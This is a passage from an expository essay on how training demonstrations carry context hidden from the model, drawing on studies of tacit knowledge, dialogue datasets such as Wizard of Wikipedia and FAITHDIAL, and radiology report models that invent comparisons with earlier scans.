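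Polanyi also held that stating a rule may not help anyone follow it. *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) gives the rule for balancing on a bicycle. To correct a lean of angle $a$ at speed $v$, the rider steers into a curve whose radius is proportional to $v^2/a$, but nobody learns to ride from this rule. Polanyi concludes that all explicit knowledge depends on a tacit ability to understand and apply it, and that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable".

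The remedy requires less than the full context that this conclusion, taken literally, would rule out in any prompt. The prompt only has to supply what the annotator knows and the model lacks, because the model already has whatever it absorbed in pretraining, just as a reader brings tacit understanding to a text.

Polanyi's account of teaching is fairly encouraging for supervised fine-tuning. University students learn to identify rocks and plants in practical classes. The teacher cannot fully say what distinguishes one specimen from another, so the students have to discover it. Demonstrations can teach a model in the same way, provided the model sees the same information as the expert, just as the student and teacher look at the same rock. In the two-box game, a tacit skill is part of the expert's rule for getting from $x$ and $z$ to $y$, not part of the hidden context $z$.

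So a skill that an expert can't explain is not an obstacle by itself, unless the task is beyond the model. It becomes one when the expert applies the skill to something missing from the prompt. Suppose a doctor sees that a patient looks gravely ill and marks the case urgent, but the developers' prompt contains only the blood results. The doctor may be unable to say what in the patient's face showed this. A description of the face would probably not be enough either, since, as Polanyi points out, any description of a person usually fits millions of others. A photograph might be enough if the model can process images. Otherwise, the developers should cut the word "urgent" from the answer.

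### Knowledge that seems too obvious to mention

When questioned, the surgeons supplied much of what they had omitted, so most of it was not tacit in this strong sense. They just hadn't thought to mention it. An annotator might likewise forget to write down that the customer complained last month, and a checklist or a colleague's question would probably recover the fact.

Questions are less useful when the writer leaves out a fact because they assume readers know it. Elizabeth Newton, then a psychology student at Stanford, demonstrated this kind of misjudgement in 1990 by having some participants tap out the rhythm of a well-known song, such as "Happy Birthday", while others tried to name it. The tappers predicted that listeners would recognise about half of the songs, but the listeners recognised 3 out of 120, according to the University of Arizona's account of the study. A tapper hears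 the melody in their head and cannot easily imagine the taps without it.

Tapping removes nearly everything that identifies a song. Written prompts carry much more, but people misjudge their readers in ordinary prose too. *Egocentrism over e-mail* (2005) reports five experiments in which people tended to overestimate how well they communicate by e-mail, and traces this to the difficulty of setting aside one's own perspective. People also don't see their extra knowledge as a handicap. In *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others* (Loewenstein, Moore and Weber, 2006), participants predicted how well uninformed people would do at a task. The participants valued having more information themselves, even when it reduced what they earned from their predictions.

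An annotator cannot fix this by trying harder, but a second person who has not seen the file can help by writing their own answer to the finished prompt for comparison. Anything that appears only in the annotator's answer either came from context missing from the prompt or was a free choice of wording. This check takes roughly as much work as a second annotation for each example, and it would still miss whatever both people know and the model does not.

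### When prompts leave requirements out

People often leave things out of the prompts they write for language models. Such omissions are normal in human communication, as linguists cited in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) observed long before chatbots existed. Models sometimes respond by hedging, refusing or asking for clarification, but they often fill in the missing information themselves.

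*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models meet requirements that their prompts leave out. The researchers chose three tasks (explaining code, advising travellers and describing products) and collected 20 plausible requirements for each, such as warning travellers about the weather. Some came from prompts already in use, and a language model proposed others after looking for possible or actual failures. The researchers kept a requirement only if at least one of three human annotators considered it important. They then wrote prompts that each stated 10 of the 20 requirements and checked the models' answers against all 20. Because they fixed the share of omissions themselves, the experiment shows the effects of omissions but not how common they are.

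Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average. Yet in 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. They did best with format requirements, such as opening with a summary (70.7% of cases), and worst with requirements that apply only under certain conditions (22.9%).

Filling a gap in this way was fragile. When developers updated a model, performance on 5.9% of unstated requirements fell by more than 20%, nearly twice the share for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, for example, answers became 48% less likely to be easy to skim. Users who were already getting skimmable answers would have had no reason to ask for them in the prompt.

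These requirements describe what an answer should be like, and models can pick up common preferences from training. A model may well infer that a traveller would like a visa reminder, but it has no comparable way to infer a hidden fact, such as which depot is holding a parcel. The 41.1% is therefore a poor guide to how often a model could supply an omitted fact.

Stating everything doesn't solve the problem either. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B met a requirement 98.7% of the time on average when it was the only one in the prompt. When the prompt stated 19, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama. A few requirements conflicted with each other, but the models also met many of the others less often. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle long lists better. Still, under the proposal, each item an annotator adds as a precaution may make the model more likely to neglect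 another.

### Twenty things to write down

Small omissions add up quickly. Suppose 20 items matter to an answer, and an annotator writes down each one with probability 0.95, independently of the rest. The chance that the prompt contains all 20 is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%.

| Chance of writing down each item | Prompts with all 20 items | Items missing on average |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.02% | 6.8 |
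| 95% | 36% | 1 |
| 99% | 82% | 0.2 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 0.02 |

The surgeons in the cricothyrotomy study reached the 66% in the top row with an interviewer's help. An annotator who reached 95% would do far better, but about 6,400 of 10,000 demonstrations would still be incomplete, and the training loss would not show which ones.

Real omissions are not independent. An annotator in a hurry may skip five items at once and none the next day. When the same number of omissions falls on fewer prompts, more prompts are complete. The calculation also counts a prompt with 19 of the 20 items as a failure, although the missing item may affect only a minor detail of the answer. Exactly one item is missing in 38% of cases.

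A prompt needs only the information that changes the answer and that the model lacks. If that reduces the list from 20 items to 5, an annotator who still includes each item 95% of the time produces a complete prompt 77% of the time. Shorter lists can also work better. Yang and colleagues started from prompts that stated 19 requirements and used an algorithm to search for a better subset. The resulting prompts were 41–45% shorter and improved Llama's performance by 3.8% on average across all 20 requirements.

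An annotator can realistically find the facts that change an answer, at least those behind the claims it makes. They can go through the finished text and ask where each claim came from, which is much easier than listing everything they know and resembles the probing that helped the surgeons. They can then remove any claim whose source they can't name. But this will miss facts that kept something out of the answer. For example, a support agent might not offer a refund because the customer has already had one, and nothing in the reply would prompt the annotator to record that.

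Judging what the model lacks is harder. Developers can test a model's knowledge, as later experiments do, but annotators cannot see it, and prompt writers seem to judge it poorly. Models met 65.2% of the requirements that Yang and colleagues took from existing prompts without being told, compared with 41.1% of all requirements. Developers had apparently spent much of their effort on instructions that the models did not need. The original proposal avoided this problem by having annotators write everything down, but a shorter list requires them to judge what the model lacks.

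This is easiest with private information, such as an order record or a patient's chart, which the annotator should always include where relevant. With public facts, the annotator has to guess which ones the model needs, and a guess that was right for one version of the model may be wrong for the next.

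## Dialogue writers told to rely on a given passage

Developers could give annotators a passage, ask them to answer from it, and include the same passage in the prompt. Annotators would then not have to work out afterwards what they had known. Researchers at Facebook built a large collection of conversations in roughly this way, and others later checked how closely the writers kept to their sources.

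In *Wizard of Wikipedia*, Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) paired crowdworkers to chat about one of 1,365 topics, such as bowling or Gouda cheese. One worker, the apprentice, played a curious learner, and the other, the wizard, played someone well informed. Before each reply, a search system showed the wizard about 61 sentences from Wikipedia that the apprentice could not see. The wizard clicked on the most relevant sentence and then wrote the reply. A model trained to take the wizard's place receives the conversation so far and the Wikipedia text, so it seems to have everything the wizard had.

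Dinan and colleagues told the wizards to use the text to write a relevant reply rather than parrot it, and to make the reply fun and engaging if possible. The instructions they report don't forbid other material, and wizards could select "no sentence used", which they did in 6.2% of turns.

The Wikipedia text helped models predict what the wizards wrote. On topics absent from the training data, perplexity was 87.0 for a model without the text and 32.8 for one given the wizard's chosen sentence. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the loss fell from about 4.47 to 3.49, or by 22%. The remaining loss doesn't measure how much of the wizards' writing came from outside the passage, so somebody had to read the replies to find out.

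### What the wizards added

Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) did this in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* for Wizard of Wikipedia and two similar datasets, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat. In CMU-DoG, people discuss a film with access to part of its Wikipedia article. In TopicalChat, they draw on Reddit, Wikipedia and news articles.

Two annotators with a background in linguistics compared 200 replies from each dataset with the source text. They sorted the replies into five classes: fully supported, wholly unsupported, partly unsupported, generic (such as "Sounds good") and uncooperative (supported but unhelpful to the other speaker). They also labelled the purpose of each reply, such as giving an opinion or asking a question. Dziri and colleagues call unsupported content a hallucination even when it is true, so their figures don't measure how many replies were false.

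In Wizard of Wikipedia, 62.0% of the replies contained unsupported content, although the sample left out turns in which the wizard had selected no sentence. About a third of these replies had no support at all, and the rest mixed supported and unsupported content. The share of replies with unsupported content was 66.5% in CMU-DoG and 63.9% in TopicalChat. Dziri and colleagues also asked trained crowdworkers to judge another 4,000 Wizard of Wikipedia replies, who found unsupported content in 74.4% of them.

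More than half of the unsupported replies in each dataset expressed opinions, feelings or personal experiences. Others brought in outside facts. One wizard, given a sentence about stories in which time travellers change history, replied that their favourite version of time travel was in *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*. Some wizards invented a persona.

These writers were making conversation, and people seem to like it. They had not forgotten to mention anything, as the surgeons had. When Dinan and colleagues had people chat with human wizards and with models about topics from the training data, the wizards' replies shared the fewest words with the topic's Wikipedia page and got the highest ratings, averaging 4.13 out of 5 against 3.43 for the best model.

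The audit's percentages overstate how much was hidden from a model, because the annotators checked replies against the source text but not against the conversation. In one example, the apprentice complains that romance is portrayed as grand, unattainable gestures, and the wizard agrees that it is portrayed as impossible actions. Dziri and colleagues class the reply as partly unsupported, but a model could read the apprentice's remark in its prompt. However, a model that received only the chosen sentence would not see facts the wizard took from the other 60 or so sentences on the screen.

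### Whether the models copied it

Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned three models (GPT-2, DoHA and CTRL) on each dataset, and the same two annotators judged 200 replies from each. GPT-2 is a general language model from 2019. DoHA processes the source and the conversation separately. CTRL is GPT-2 with extra control tokens that steer it towards objective, supported replies.

| Writer of the replies | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
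|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62.0% | 66.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-2 | 81.2% | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| DoHA | 68.5% | 72.5% | 78.0% |
| CTRL | 36.0% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

(Share of replies with unsupported content.)

A gap of six points could easily be chance with samples of 200, but GPT-2's gap of 19 points on Wizard of Wikipedia could not. The share of replies with no support rose even more, from 19.7% to 66.0%. CTRL did much better than the human writers on that dataset, but the annotators judged 42.0% of its replies uncooperative, mostly because it copied large pieces of the source without fitting them to the conversation.

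A model that copied the wizards perfectly would add unsupported content exactly as often as they did, so imitation alone doesn't explain why GPT-2 added more. Dziri and colleagues suggest several other causes, including the method for sampling words, patterns learned in pretraining and a tendency for models to build on their own earlier mistakes, but they did not test any of them.

When a user asked GPT-2 what it thought about cinematography, it replied that it was studying the subject and had been doing photography for over 15 years. A human wizard who wrote that might have been telling the truth, but the model has learned to talk about personal experiences without having any.

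### Introductions used as summaries

The dialogue audit did not check whether the additions were true. An earlier study of news summaries, *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), did check this for additions made by models. It examined XSum, a dataset of 226,711 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Each summary is the introductory sentence the journalist wrote above the article, and it often includes details that the rest of the article never repeats, such as a person's first name or the year of an election.

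Three annotators checked each summary of 500 articles and marked anything the article did not support. In 76.9% of the journalists' summary sentences, all three marked at least one word in common. For four models trained on such pairs of articles and summaries, the figure was 73.1% to 79.3%, so the models added unsupported material about as often as the journalists had.

The models' additions, however, were mostly wrong. Maynez and colleagues assumed the journalists' extra details were true and did not check them. Annotators did check the models' summaries, with access to Wikipedia and Google, and found that over 90% of the added information was wrong. Given an article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London, one model wrote that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected mayor. The standard was strict, since a summary counted as true only if all three annotators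 said so, but a looser one would hardly reverse the result. The models had learned to add details without having the facts that the journalists drew on.

Pretraining helped a little. The one model of the four that started from pretrained weights produced unfaithful but true summaries 7.8% of the time, compared with 2.6% to 5.4% for the others. The 90% figure describes these four models from 2020, which had far less factual knowledge than current ones. A modern model could probably give the year of a London election without being told it, but not what a source told a reporter that morning.

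### Editing the replies afterwards

Developers who wanted to keep the wizards' personal remarks could in principle supply the missing context by describing the wizard's life in the prompt. They would then have to include a similar description, presumably fictional, every time someone used the model. Removing the remarks makes more sense for a system meant to pass on information.

For *FAITHDIAL*, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) hired crowdworkers to edit the wizard's replies in 5,649 Wizard of Wikipedia conversations. The workers checked each reply against its Wikipedia sentence and replaced whatever the sentence did not support with something it did. They had to paraphrase rather than copy. If the sentence did not answer the apprentice's question, the wizard, now playing a bot, had to admit not knowing and then give information from the sentence.

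In one conversation, the apprentice says they are terrified of sharks and asks whether the wizard surfs. The original wizard says they love to surf, while the edited one replies that a virtual bot can't surf, sympathises about the sharks and explains where on a wave a surfer rides.

The workers edited 84.7% of the wizards' replies. They also changed 28.1% of the apprentices' messages, because some no longer made sense after the edits. Three new workers then judged 500 edited replies and found 94.4% of them faithful, compared with 20.9% in the original data. Some of the other original replies were generic or uncooperative rather than unsupported. Giving writers a source did little to keep them to it, but having a second person check each reply against that source removed nearly all the unsupported content.

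It was also much cheaper than interviewing experts. Tasks took about six minutes on average, although recruiting ten reliable workers required a qualification test, a pilot round and daily checks of their output. The work was easy partly because the sources averaged only 27 words.

Dziri and colleagues trained one copy of the model T5 on the original replies and another on the edited ones. Human raters then judged 200 replies from each copy, all to the same kind of prompt.

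| Measure | Trained on original replies | Trained on edited replies |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with unsupported content | 55.8% | 23.2% |
| Cooperativeness (1 to 4) | 2.97 | 3.63 |
| Engagingness (1 to 4) | 1.72 | 2.33 |

This is close to the controlled comparison needed to test the hidden-context explanation. The edited set was about a third the size of the original, so the improvement did not come from more data. But besides changing the unsupported claims, the workers gave the wizard a bot's identity and wrote many admissions of ignorance, so removing hidden context may not explain the whole improvement.

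Unsupported content in the model's replies fell by more than half but remained far more common than in the edited demonstrations. Other causes, such as a failure to use the passage in the prompt, presumably produced most of the rest. Earlier training on the original replies did no lasting damage. A T5 model trained first on the originals and then on the edited replies added unsupported content 20.9% of the time.

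The admissions of ignorance also had an effect. In a sample of 45 edited conversations, 48% contained messages that the wizard could not answer from the source. After editing, an average of one third of the wizard's replies in those conversations admitted this. Dziri and colleagues then tested models on 200 unanswerable questions. Their best model trained on edited replies responded appropriately to 83.2% of them, compared with 33.3% for a model trained on the originals. The two models were also trained with different methods, so the data may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result fits the earlier argument that a model trained to imitate people admits ignorance only if those people sometimes do.

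Editing also seems to have made the model more engaging, but raters scored engagingness only for replies they had already judged faithful. The scores therefore leave out every reply with an invented hobby or an unsupported opinion, and those may be the ones people enjoy. Results on other datasets were mixed. Dziri and colleagues compared T5 trained on TopicalChat with T5 trained on the edited replies, testing both on TopicalChat. The model trained on edited replies added unsupported content less often (41.0% against 71.4%), but raters found its faithful replies less cooperative and less engaging. On CMU-DoG, its replies were less cooperative but more engaging.

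### Models that lose track of the conversation

Two years later, in *CHARP*, Ghaddar, Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues (2024) found a possible side effect of training on the edited replies. The models seemed to need little of the conversation beyond the latest message. One trained on only that message scored 15.0 on BLEU, which measures word overlap with the reference reply, and one trained on the whole conversation scored 15.5.

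To test this directly, they rewrote 1,080 conversations so that the source contained two facts, only one of them relevant. In one conversation, the apprentice, whose sister works in a French bakery, asks which other country might suit the sister. The source gives the number of bakeries in France and in Germany. The last message mentions France in the easy version, but in the hard version the model has to remember it from earlier in the conversation.

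Two small models trained on the edited replies answered only 10% and 13% of the hard questions correctly. They almost never added outside information, but about half or more of their replies repeated the whole source or only its irrelevant half. They answered only 23% and 21% of the easy version correctly, which shows that they often failed to use the latest message as well as the earlier conversation.

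Ghaddar and colleagues also compared two versions of Llama-2-7B on the hard questions, one fine-tuned on the edited replies and the other given only three examples in its prompt.

| Reply to a hard question | Fine-tuned | Three examples only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 27% | 13% |
| Answers the question but adds outside information | 0% | 37% |
| Repeats the whole source | 35% | 9% |
| Repeats only the irrelevant fact | 19% | 0% |
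| Claims not to know, though the source has the answer | 13% | 0% |
| Wrongly merges the two facts | 5% | 9% |
| Other errors, including severe hallucination | 1% | 32% |

Fine-tuning doubled the share of correct replies by the strict count in the first row. In the first two rows combined, though, the model without fine-tuning addressed the question half the time, and the fine-tuned model only 27% of the time. Fine-tuning eliminated the outside additions and nearly all the severe errors, but it also taught the model to recite its source. The false claims of ignorance seem to result directly from the editing rule, which required workers to admit ignorance and then present the passage anyway.

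The editing may not have caused the rest. In the original dataset, the wizard had picked the sentence that suited the reply, so a model could do well by rephrasing it without learning to choose between facts. Ghaddar and colleagues did not test a model trained on the unedited replies, and such a model might have had the same weakness.

The definition of faithfulness probably contributed too. The workers checked replies only against the source sentence, as in the earlier audit, so they could mark a reply as unsupported for using something the apprentice had said. An automatic checker trained on their labels flagged 16.0% of the correct answers in Ghaddar and colleagues' test as hallucinations, but only 0.6% of the replies from one of the small models that had done badly. Anyone removing unsupported content needs to count the whole prompt as support, including the conversation.

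### Human writers since 2025

Most of the models in these studies are long obsolete, but human writers' habits have probably changed less. In a recent medical study, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025), specialist doctors wrote notes on 97 clinic visits they had not attended, using only the recordings and transcripts. Reviewers who did not know who or what had written each note reported hallucinated content in 20% of the doctors' notes and 31% of an AI system's notes.

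Suki, the company that makes the system, ran the study. Only five doctors wrote all the human notes, so one or two careless writers could have raised the figure considerably. The figure is a share of whole notes, so it is hard to compare with the 2022 audit's share of chat replies. But the doctors were working from a fixed source and had no reason to be entertaining, and reviewers still found additions in their notes.

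*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) studied hospital summaries from an older database, MIMIC-III. The clinicians who wrote them could draw on notes from other units, outpatient records and bedside conversations, none of which the database contains. A model trained to produce these summaries from the database's notes would therefore lack a good deal of context that the clinicians had.

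Their work also shows that checking claims against a patient's whole record is slow and uncertain. Three clinicians judged whether the patient's records supported each statement. They agreed on 88.5% of the individual claims in summaries by a language model, but on only 73.3% of those in the human summaries. All the judgements took 1,618 hours, or about 2.4 minutes each. The kind of editing that took minutes per task with a 27-word source could take hours for a single summary if the source were a whole hospital record.

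*Efficient Tuning of Large Language Models for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (2025) still trains and tests dialogue models on the original wizard replies. *VISTA* (2025) uses them as examples of naturally occurring hallucination to test fact-checking methods.

Neither paper repeats the 2022 audit on newly written human conversations, and some developers no longer ask people to write them. For part of *TalkFa* (2026), a collection of conversations in Farsi, GPT-4o turned Wikipedia paragraphs into about 4,200 short dialogues. Two native speakers then reviewed and revised every one, checking each line against its source paragraph.

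## Radiology reports that mention earlier scans

A radiologist who reads a chest X-ray usually looks at the patient's earlier ones too, and writes sentences such as "heart size is unchanged". Many developers have trained report-writing models on the new image alone, paired with the radiologist's full report. The hidden context is the earlier scan, which is in the hospital's archive, so nobody has to remember it or put it into words. Developers can therefore try both remedies, cutting the comparison from the report or adding the earlier scan to the prompt.

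Much of this research uses MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 377,110 chest X-ray images with their reports. *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar, 2022) searched the reports for 18 words that tend to signal a comparison and found at least one in 76.3% of them. The count is somewhat too high, because "change" can also describe a finding, as in "emphysematous changes".

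"Unchanged" appeared in 28.5% of the reports and "stable" in 19.0%, compared with 9.6% for "improve" and 7.5% for "worse". A model that has seen no earlier scan can therefore often match the radiologist by writing that nothing has changed. This earns it a better score on the usual tests, which measure how similar a generated report is to the radiologist's. But a false "stable" could delay treatment for a patient whose disease is advancing. Below, "invented comparison" means a comparison with a scan that the model never received, even if the comparison happens to be true.

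### Cutting the comparisons out

In *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation*, Quigley, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) trained a small model called RadTex on MIMIC-CXR, using the same kind of token-by-token loss as SFT. Of the reports it generated, 43.0% referred to earlier reports that it had never received. They then deleted training sentences containing "prior" or "compar" and retrained the model from scratch. The invented references fell by 99.8%, to roughly one report in a thousand. A score for naming the right medical conditions fell by 4.0%.

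This is strong evidence that the demonstrations caused the invented comparisons. However, the researchers used the same word search to clean the training data and to count the comparisons afterwards. The finished model had stopped using the expressions they deleted, but it still used others that imply an earlier scan. One of its reports, printed in the paper, describes part of the chest as "stable in appearance" and mentions a "residual" pocket of fluid, and neither phrase contains a word from the search.

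Ramesh and colleagues edited the reports more finely. They first had GPT-3 rewrite sentences that contained comparisons, and the results scored 0.56 for agreement with hand-edited reports, where 1 is perfect. A smaller model that only deleted individual words scored 0.84 and cost less. They estimated that GPT-3 would cost $92,000 for the whole collection, or $16,560 if a filter first picked out the sentences that needed rewriting. They therefore used the deletion model, which reduced comparison words by 68.3% but left some broken sentences, such as "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours."

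They then retrained an existing system, which assembles reports from stored text, and named the result CXR-ReDonE. Its reports were slightly closer than the original system's to a set that a radiologist and two medical students had edited by hand. The paper illustrates the drop in invented comparisons with examples but gives no count.

If someone deletes "heart size is stable", the report no longer describes the heart. The editors of the hand-edited set had instructions to replace such sentences with a description of the heart's present state. An automatic editor cannot do this because that information is in the image, not in the sentence. Some of RadTex's lost accuracy may come from deletions of this kind.

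*RA-RRG* (2025) describes a system that works from key phrases extracted from reports rather than from whole sentences. The word "prior" appeared in 0.98% of the reports it generated, compared with 7.70% and 24.31% for two systems trained on sentences that mention earlier scans.

### Penalising comparisons

In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tried to stop a model already trained on MIMIC-CXR from hallucinating references to earlier scans. They had GPT-4 edit about 20,000 reports to remove comparisons with earlier scans, so that "Consolidation has worsened" became "Consolidation is present". They then paired each original report with its edited version and trained the model to favor the edited one.

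Their method, direct preference optimisation, compares the model with its own earlier self. If $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the edited report, $y^-$ the original, $p_0$ the model before this training and $p_\theta$ the model now, the loss is

$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls when the edited report gains probability relative to the original. Most lines in a pair are identical, so the researchers also tried giving those lines half weight or none. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on the edited reports in the ordinary way.

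| Further training | Lines per report with a comparison word | Reports with at least one | Reports with a major error (33 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 51.6% | 64% |
| SFT on edited reports | 1.28 | 56.0% | 61% |
| Preference training, all lines equal | 0.42 | 27.4% | 64% |
| Preference training, unrelated lines at half weight | 0.28 | 20.9% | 85% |
| Preference training, unrelated lines ignored | 0.39 | 25.2% | 70% |

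A radiologist or radiology trainee judged that the version with the fewest comparisons also made the most major errors. The rise from 64% to 85% is only seven cases and could be chance, but one of the two automatic accuracy scores also fell significantly.

Banerjee and colleagues conclude that better data alone does not stop the invented comparisons, since SFT on the edited reports made almost no difference. But the model may have copied comparisons that the editing missed. GPT-4 removed only about 60% of them, which left an average of about 1.2 lines with a comparison word in each edited report, and the fine-tuned model's reports averaged 1.28. (Both figures include innocent uses of words such as "lower".) Quigley and colleagues, by contrast, deleted nearly all the comparisons of the kind they later counted. Preference training on the same imperfect edits can push comparisons below their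 rate in the edited reports, because it penalises the difference between the original and edited versions.

In *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object to cleaning the data. They argue that a model that never sees a comparison in training cannot make one later, even when given the earlier scan. Instead of changing the weights, they add a fixed vector to the model's activations as it writes. A hospital could switch this off for patients with earlier scans. On MIMIC-CXR, the method lowered a detector's average score for references to the past by a fifth, from 0.237 to 0.189. Retraining achieved a much larger reduction for RadTex, although the two measures differ.

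### Giving the model the earlier scan

Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues (2024) took the opposite approach in *MAIRA-2*. Their model, developed at Microsoft, receives the current front and side views, the earlier front view and the earlier report. It also receives three short sections of the current report, which give the reason for the examination, the technique, and the earlier scans the radiologist consulted. If the patient has no earlier scan, the prompt omits the earlier material. The prompts in *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) follow the same rule.

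To find out what each input contributed, Bannur and colleagues withheld the earlier scan (with its report), the comparison note, or both. In some tests they withheld these inputs only when running the model, and in others they also left them out of training. All 2,181 test cases came from patients who had an earlier scan.

| Inputs | Reports with a comparison | Sentences supported by the radiologist's report | Score for naming the right findings (out of 100) |
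|---|---|---|---|
| Everything supplied | 85.6% | 52.6% | 43.7 |
| Scan withheld at use | 72.9% | 51.5% | 39.2 |
| Note withheld at use | 71.2% | 47.9% | 39.9 |
| Both withheld at use | 38.6% | 45.5% | 35.8 |
| Scan never supplied | 82.8% | 52.5% | 40.0 |
| Neither ever supplied | 75.8% | 50.6% | 39.3 |

The radiologists made a comparison in 91.8% of these cases. A model that had never received an earlier scan or a note made one in 75.8%, and all of those comparisons were invented. When given all the context, the model made comparisons more often, as it should, because it had something to compare.

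Accuracy rose less than the hidden-context explanation might suggest. The share of supported sentences increased only from 50.6% to 52.6%, and a model given the note but not the scan reached 52.5%. Bannur and colleagues suspect that the model relies on shortcuts in the text and makes too little use of the extra images. It seems to use the note to decide whether to write a comparison, while the scan helps less than one would hope in making that comparison accurate. But these scores cover every sentence in the report, so they may hide a larger improvement in the comparisons.

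When a prompt includes the comparison note but not the earlier image, the model can read that an earlier scan exists but cannot see it. This is partial disclosure, and a model that imitates an expert has to guess at the rest. *CCD* (2025) reports lower scores with such prompts.

In *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) took a model trained with all the inputs and added them in steps. On their main test set, a score for clinical accuracy in the detailed findings rose from 40.6 with one image to 43.4 with every input. The last step, which added the earlier scans and the comparison note, contributed only 0.3 points. In the report's short concluding section, it contributed 1.2 of the 5.5 points gained. Additional current views of the chest, the reason for the examination and the technique accounted for the rest.

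### When no earlier scan is available

Training with the earlier scan also led models to make fewer comparisons when they didn't have it. When Bannur and colleagues withheld both the scan and the note from a model trained with them, the share of its reports with a comparison fell to 38.6%, about half the rate of the model that had never received either. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Google's medical model MedGemma-4B, one with the clinical context and one without, and tested both without it. They counted reports that contained any of 33 words such as "new" or "stable". In the findings, the share was 10.7% for the copy trained with context and 22.9% for the other. In the conclusions, it was 25.8% and 43.8%.

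These reductions are large, but ideally the rates would be near zero. MAIRA-2's training data may explain part of the remainder. About half of the examples came from American hospitals whose records the researchers could not link over time. Those reports could still mention earlier scans, so the model was still trained on comparisons with scans that were missing from the prompt.

A model that had never received the side view or the technique section mentioned a side view in 36.1% of reports. A model trained with both inputs mentioned one in only 5.1% of reports when the researchers withheld them.

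Developers could keep "unchanged" in examples where the earlier scan is in the prompt and delete it where the scan is missing. This would teach the model to compare scans only when it has the earlier one, and would avoid Li and colleagues' objection that cleaned data destroys the ability to compare altogether. Bannur and colleagues left the comparisons in the unlinked reports, so their results don't show how well this approach would work.

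A model trained with the records can do worse when they are missing than one trained without them. With both inputs withheld at use, 45.5% of MAIRA-2's sentences had support, compared with 50.6% for the model that had never had them. A hospital that loses its link to the archive might then be better off with the simpler model. Kang and colleagues found less of a disadvantage. When tested without context, the copy trained with it scored 0.5 points higher on the findings and 1.1 points lower on the conclusions than the copy trained without it.

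### What the earlier scan leaves out

Attaching one earlier X-ray does not give the model everything the radiologist used. MAIRA-2 receives a single earlier front view, and Kang and colleagues used at most the two most recent examinations, but a radiologist may compare the image with a CT scan or an X-ray from years before. Some reports even refer to later scans. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one that describes air around a lung as "decreased in size on a subsequent radiograph", which no earlier scan could support.

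The patient's history is only partly available. The stated reason for an examination may be a few words, while the radiologist may also have read the medical record or spoken to the referring doctor, and a phone call may leave no record to attach. A partial history can itself lead a model to invent a finding. In one of Bannur and colleagues' examples, the prompt included no earlier scan, but the reason for the examination mentioned a previous pneumothorax (air around the lung). MAIRA-2 wrote that the "previously noted pneumothorax has cleared".

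Removing everything that depends on history would take a lot out of the reports. For a separate task, in which the model marks each finding on the image, Bannur and colleagues had GPT-4 split reports into single findings and leave out clinical interpretation. On ordinary MIMIC-CXR reports, this removed over 96% of the mentions of pneumonia, because radiologists usually offer pneumonia as an explanation of a shadow rather than something they see directly. The remaining text was easier to check against the image, but it no longer addressed what may have been the referring doctor's main question.

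Models also lose detail from the current image. MAIRA-2 receives each X-ray at 518 by 518 pixels, and Banerjee and colleagues' model at 224 by 224. Radiologists work with much larger images, so they may report a hairline fracture that isn't visible in the model's copy. Models also lose the scale. *Automatic Fine-grained Segmentation-assisted Report Generation* (2025) describes two models that give distances in centimetres, such as how far a breathing tube ends from the point where the windpipe divides, although they have no reference for length. These distances are sometimes correct, but they are guesses based on numbers in the training data. Developers could probably supply a scale fairly easily once they noticed it was missing.

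### The price of each remedy

Removing comparisons from the training reports requires no patient records, and after one round of editing and retraining, the model can run on a single image. But doctors need comparisons. In one test case from *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, a patient on the second day of antibiotics has come for follow-up imaging, and the doctor wants to know whether the lungs are better or worse. A model trained without comparisons could describe the fluid around the lung but could not report that it had increased.

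Harrison.Rad 1.5 and GPT-5.4 were both given the earlier image, and both correctly described the worsening. Subtler changes, such as a fracture that was invisible on the earlier scan, are harder for Harrison.Rad 1.5 to find in one pass, so its developer's product reads the two scans separately and then compares the results.

Supplying the earlier scan requires a reliable archive in both training and use. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026) lists the ways this can fail: earlier studies may be unavailable, come from another hospital, follow a different imaging protocol or use inconsistent terms. If the prompt includes an earlier report, the model may also copy it, so the instructions in *Transition-Aware best-of-N sampling for Longitudinal Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) forbid copying it word for word.

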